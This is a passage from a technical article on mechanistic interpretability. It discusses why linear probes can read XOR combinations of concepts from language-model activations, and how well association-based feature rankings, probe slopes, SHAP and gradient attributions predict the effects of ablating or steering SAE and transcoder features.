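The two results are compatible because the probe has 5,120 activations to work with, and some of them may respond to the combination. They do not even have to encode the XOR itself, because

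A XOR B = A + B − 2(A AND B) = 2(A OR B) − A − B.

If a layer has separate directions for A, for B and for either A AND B or A OR B, a weighted sum of the activations gives the XOR exactly, just as a linear regression can fit XOR once it has a product column. A successful XOR probe therefore shows that the activations contain some information about the interaction, but not that the model calculated an XOR.

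A statement about where a city is is true if it names the right place without "not", or the wrong place with "not". The XOR of "true" and "contains not" is therefore whether the city and the place match, which is useful for a model to represent.

In another test, Marks subtracted the average activation vector of the negated statements from the activations of each negated statement, and subtracted the average for the other statements from each of those. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but probes could still predict the XOR of "not" with "Alice" and with truth. Linear erasure therefore did not remove all the information about "not", because "begins with Alice" and its XOR with "contains not" together determine whether the text contains "not".

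### Replications and rival explanations

Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One reader put the names in front of Amazon reviews and used a different model. Probes predicted the name and the review's sentiment with over 90 per cent accuracy each, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two varied by layer and never exceeded 75 per cent. The reader called this result preliminary. Another reader reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR probes passed 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one point in training.

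The relevant accuracy threshold for these experiments is 75 per cent, because a linear rule can reach it even when the features do not encode an interaction. The Amazon result is therefore no evidence of a readable XOR, although 75 per cent may look well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reporting the probe's accuracy separately for each of the four combinations would reveal such a rule, because it fails on one of them almost every time.

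Small data sets can also distort probe accuracies. When Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the experiment, some probes scored well below 50 per cent. He traced this to the way he had split the data. If statements that mention India are mostly true in the training part of a balanced set, they must be mostly false in the test part. A probe that learns this accidental pattern therefore does worse than guessing. He repeated the probing with 10,000 newly generated texts to check that the below-chance scores disappeared with more data.

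Marks used the shuffled network to test the simplest explanation, that an XOR becomes readable by chance because a layer has so many activations, and concluded that this explanation was wrong. A reader objected that the test was weak because training may favour activations that suit many tasks, and shuffling the weights would destroy that property. Another reader passed artificial data through randomly initialised networks and found that XORs could become readable without training if the networks had enough redundancy.

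Marks gave the most weight to a different explanation, that a probe could add up the signals of many features that are each weakly correlated with A AND B. These features may exist because a model has reasons to represent some combinations, such as the first name Michael with the last name Jordan. He still found it surprising that this would give nearly perfect accuracy for arbitrary pairs.

A related proposal is that the model computes A slightly differently when B is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both. Even a small difference could be enough for a probe to detect the XOR, as long as it is systematic. Others suggested that the model computes many combinations early because some may be useful later. Under the first two explanations, the XOR is a by-product that the output may not depend on.

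No layer can make every possible XOR readable by linear probes. There are about 2ⁿ XORs of n concepts, including those of three or more concepts. In the discussion of the post, a reader used a theorem about matrices to prove that a layer needs roughly 2^(n/2) activations for linear probes to read them all. A layer with 5,120 activations therefore can't make every XOR of 25 concepts readable.

Readable XORs also affect ordinary probes. Suppose someone trains a probe for A on texts that never contain B. A and A XOR B are identical in those texts, so the probe may rely equally on both directions. If it does, the two contributions cancel in texts with B, where A XOR B is the opposite of A, and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. In Marks's data, truth probes trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but those trained on statements without negation worked less well on negated ones.

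The problem is usually milder than this argument suggests, probably because activations vary less along the XOR directions. The main direction of variation in the data separated negated statements from the rest, and the third separated Alice from Bob. The XOR of these two distinctions was visible only from about the sixth direction onward. Including all combinations of the relevant concepts in the probe's training data can reduce the risk further.

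### Does association predict the effect of an intervention?

Finding a concept with a probe, or features with an SAE, leaves open whether a strong association means a large effect on the output. Many researchers rank SAE features by association, using correlations, class-mean differences or statistical tests, and then ablate or steer the top ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines how well such rankings predict the effects of these interventions.

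They compared two predictions. The first comes from a linear probe that predicts the model's output from the strength of a feature's direction at the last word piece of the prompt. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average size of the edit gives a predicted change. The second uses the model's gradient:

attribution = average over prompts of (edit to the activations) · (gradient of the output).

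This is the first-order effect of the edit, the change it would cause if the output varied linearly near each prompt. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt to get the gradient.

The data alone can't determine this attribution. If there are only two prompts, their activations differ along one line, so two models can give the same outputs on both prompts while their slopes in a direction perpendicular to that line differ by any amount. In the experiments, groups of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, and nearly all of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts varied.

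Guo and colleagues proved that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

- Curvature. A line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's average slope at the prompts themselves.
- Changes that accompany the feature. The probe's slope includes the effect of everything that varies with the feature, while the edit changes only the feature. If two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but editing the first does nothing.
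- Edits that vary with sensitivity. Ablation makes a larger edit where the feature is stronger, and the output may also be more sensitive there.

Under the AND rule, multiplying the average edit by the average slope can give the wrong average effect. Suppose A and B are both present in half the texts and both absent in the rest. Ablating A changes its value by −1/2 on average, and the slope of the output AB with respect to A is B, which averages 1/2. Multiplying these averages gives −1/4. But ablation changes A only in texts where the slope is 1, so the correct average effect is −1/2.

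When a probe's prediction differs from the gradient's, the probe may be right, because the gradient in a saturated network can miss an effect of ablation that the probe predicts correctly. Only interventions can show which prediction is better.

The researchers tested four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks that included naming capitals, simple arithmetic and completing sentences with the right name. The output was the log-probability of the answer. The table gives the attribution as a percentage of the probe's slope for unit-sized steering. It also shows how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the change when ablating a single feature changed the output.

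| Model | Median size of attribution relative to probe slope | Gradient has correct sign | Probe has correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below 50 per cent partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features, although their attributions were not negligible. Nearly all of these features were active earlier in the prompt but not at the last position, the only one the probe covered. The low figures therefore do not mean that features usually act in the opposite direction to their association. Averaging over positions removed most of this problem, but the probes still overstated the attributions overall.

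In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after completing the main analysis, so it illustrates the gap but does not measure how common the gap is.

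For very small steering steps, the attribution matched the observed slope almost perfectly. This mainly confirms the calculation, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. A better test is a step as large as the feature's highest observed activation, where the attribution still had the correct sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the observed effect usually differed from the predicted effect by more than 50%.

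The choice of measure also affected which features looked most important. In 28 comparisons, attribution identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the association-based method 3 times and the probe's slope once. In every model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the association-based method in three of the four models.

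### The same average on a balanced XOR

These results support using interventions over associations, but they do not show that the attribution can detect an XOR. The slope of A + B − 2AB with respect to A is 1 − 2B. The table applies the attribution to the ablation of A, where the change is the output after ablation minus the output before.

| A | B | Edit to A | Slope for A | Predicted change | Actual change |
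|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Average** | | **−1/2** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Each prediction is correct, but their average is zero. The probe's slope is also zero, so the gap between the two predictions is zero, as are all three of its parts. A practitioner who compared only these averages would find them equal and conclude that A has no effect. The same happens with steering, because the fixed edit is multiplied by an average slope of zero. The sets of features were scored by the size of their average effect, which would also hide a balanced XOR.

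As with ablation, the solution is to take absolute values before averaging. The average size of the predicted changes is then 1/2, which matches the absolute ablation effect. Taking absolute values requires no extra runs, because the gradient for each prompt is already available.

When both concepts are present, neither the predicted changes for A and B nor the single ablation effects add up to the effect of removing both. So the high sign agreement for single features isn't evidence that adding the predictions gives the right effect for a set of features.

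It is unclear how often averaging hides effects in real models, but effects do vary with context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from many different texts in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the score of every possible next word changed. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction.

The variation depended partly on the task. The effects of features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, often followed a few common patterns, while those of features linked to copying or applying a rule from the prompt were much more scattered. Scattered effects are expected for a copying feature because it supports a different word in each text. Its average effect on any one word could be small even if the model's output depended on it every time.

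A feature whose effect varies in this way interacts with the rest of the text, but the interaction is not necessarily an XOR, which requires the effect on the same output to change sign. To look for an XOR, a practitioner could keep the output fixed, for example as the difference between two answers, and compare the average of the feature's effects with the average of their absolute values.

### When attributions explain a probe instead of the model

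Attribution does not always have such a clear advantage. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, obtained much weaker results with integrated gradients (IG) and with SHAP, a family of methods that calculate or approximate Shapley values. They used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

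The researchers trained two probes to predict the sentiment from the SAE features. One was a logistic regression on all the features and the other was a small non-linear network on 116 of them. They used the attribution methods to explain the probes' outputs. They then steered each of the 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

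The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. The importance column compares sizes and the direction column includes signs. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
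| Non-linear | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Non-linear | IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Non-linear | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Non-linear | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | – |

SHAP and IG ranked the sizes of the effects better than the probe weights did, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in ranks. The results also depended on the choice of features. When the researchers drew random sets of 20 features instead of using all 116, no result remained significant after correction across ten draws.

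These results probably differ from those of Guo and colleagues largely because the attributions explained different functions. Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the language model's own output, so the prediction and the intervention concerned the same function. Xie and Al-Moubayed explained a separate probe and tested the explanation on GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail this test if GPT-2 used the features differently. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to treat a probe's explanation as an explanation of the model, but it is weaker evidence about SHAP or IG applied to the model directly.

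Averaging probably explains why the probe weights did better on direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average attribution is

weight × (average value in the test sentences − average value in the background sentences).

The 2,000 test sentences and the 100 background sentences came from the same collection, so their averages differ only by chance, and the sign of the difference is arbitrary. Multiplying the weights by this difference flips some of their signs at random, so the low correlation on direction is not evidence that the attributions for individual sentences have the wrong signs.

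Attributions for individual sentences followed the direction of ablation effects better than average attributions did. Among active features, the correlation was 0.144 with the linear probe and 0.094 with the non-linear one, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the average attributions. The gap is large mainly because the average attributions did so badly. On importance, the average attributions did better among active features with the non-linear probe, at 0.371 against 0.077. The attributions for individual sentences did better when inactive features were included, but this was because they gave little weight to those features, which have no effect when ablated.

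Xie and Al-Moubayed found that some attribution methods agreed strongly on the non-linear probe. IG and gradient times input had a rank correlation of 0.80, though neither closely matched the measured effects. Methods that explain the same probe can agree because they share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence about the language model.

### Planted edits and the need for interactions

To test the methods on changes with a known cause, the researchers deleted the only sentiment word from each of 100 sentences and added a short clause with a sentiment word to each of 100 neutral ones. They then checked whether each method ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. The score is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

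| Score | AUC, word added | AUC, word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Average SHAP, IG or gradient times input | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The test was only moderately reliable, because GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction for 70 per cent of additions and 77 per cent of deletions. Still, the difference between the columns is large. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the relevant features are inactive after a deletion, and attribution methods often give little credit to absent concepts. Scoring the sentence before the deletion would test this explanation.

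The average scores, which are the same for every sentence, did as well as the individual ones after an addition. Part of the success may therefore come from picking out features that are often active rather than from explaining the particular edit.

It is also doubtful that the task needed interactions. The linear probe classified 76.1 per cent of the validation sentences correctly and the non-linear probe 73.5 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, since the linear probe had all 32,768 features and the non-linear probe had only 116. Training both on the same 116 features would show whether the non-linear probe gains anything from combining them.

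Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether counting sentiment words was enough for the task. A linear classifier that counted words from a sentiment list labelled 62.9 per cent of held-out sentences correctly, 13 points below the linear SAE probe. The activity of the top features also correlated only weakly with the presence of a sentiment word. These results suggest that the features contain information beyond the words on the list, but not that the features interact, because the SAE probe was itself a weighted sum. The experiment therefore can't show whether IG or SHAP has an advantage on XOR-like features.

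### Features behind the probe and features behind the output

The remaining possibility is that a layer contains a concept that the output does not depend on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tests this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The paper uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce what a network's layers compute instead of rebuilding one vector of activations.

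For each prompt, the researchers traced which transcoder features contributed to a linear probe's score for the concept and which contributed to the model's score for its next word. Some features contributed to both scores and others to only one. The researchers then removed the features that contributed only to the probe's score, or only to the next word's score, and recorded the new probe score and how often the most likely next word changed.

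| Model and concept | Probe score before | Without probe-only features | Next word changed | Without output-only features | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

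For toxicity, the effects of the two sets of features are clearly separate in both models. Removing the probe-only features greatly reduced the probe score without changing the next word. Removing the output-only features always changed the next word and hardly affected the probe score. Across the four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, removing the output-only features changed the word in 92 to 100 per cent of cases.

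The results for truthfulness are less clear. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-only features changed the next word a quarter of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them did not change the probe score, so the unchanged next words are not evidence that the output is independent of the concept.

The two lists also overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared in both reduced the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38 per cent of cases. For truthfulness, it reduced the score to 2.9 and changed the next word in 67 per cent of cases. So a probe can depend partly on features that the output also depends on, even if other features affect only the probe.

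The test covers only one word at a time and counts a change only if a different word becomes the most likely. For example, one kind of prompt quotes a toxic message in a harassment report and ends with "The platform", and the model may predict "removed" next. The test would miss a toxicity feature that only slightly changed the probability of that word or only affected a later sentence. Palit and colleagues also note that their method can't detect anything that the transcoder leaves out or merges into one feature.

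The same procedure could help to determine whether a model uses a readable XOR or only produces it as a by-product. A practitioner could train a probe for the XOR, find the features its score depends on and remove them. If the XOR is a by-product, the probe's accuracy should fall while the model's answers stay the same. If the model uses the XOR, its answers should change too, and the changes should depend on which of the two concepts are present.
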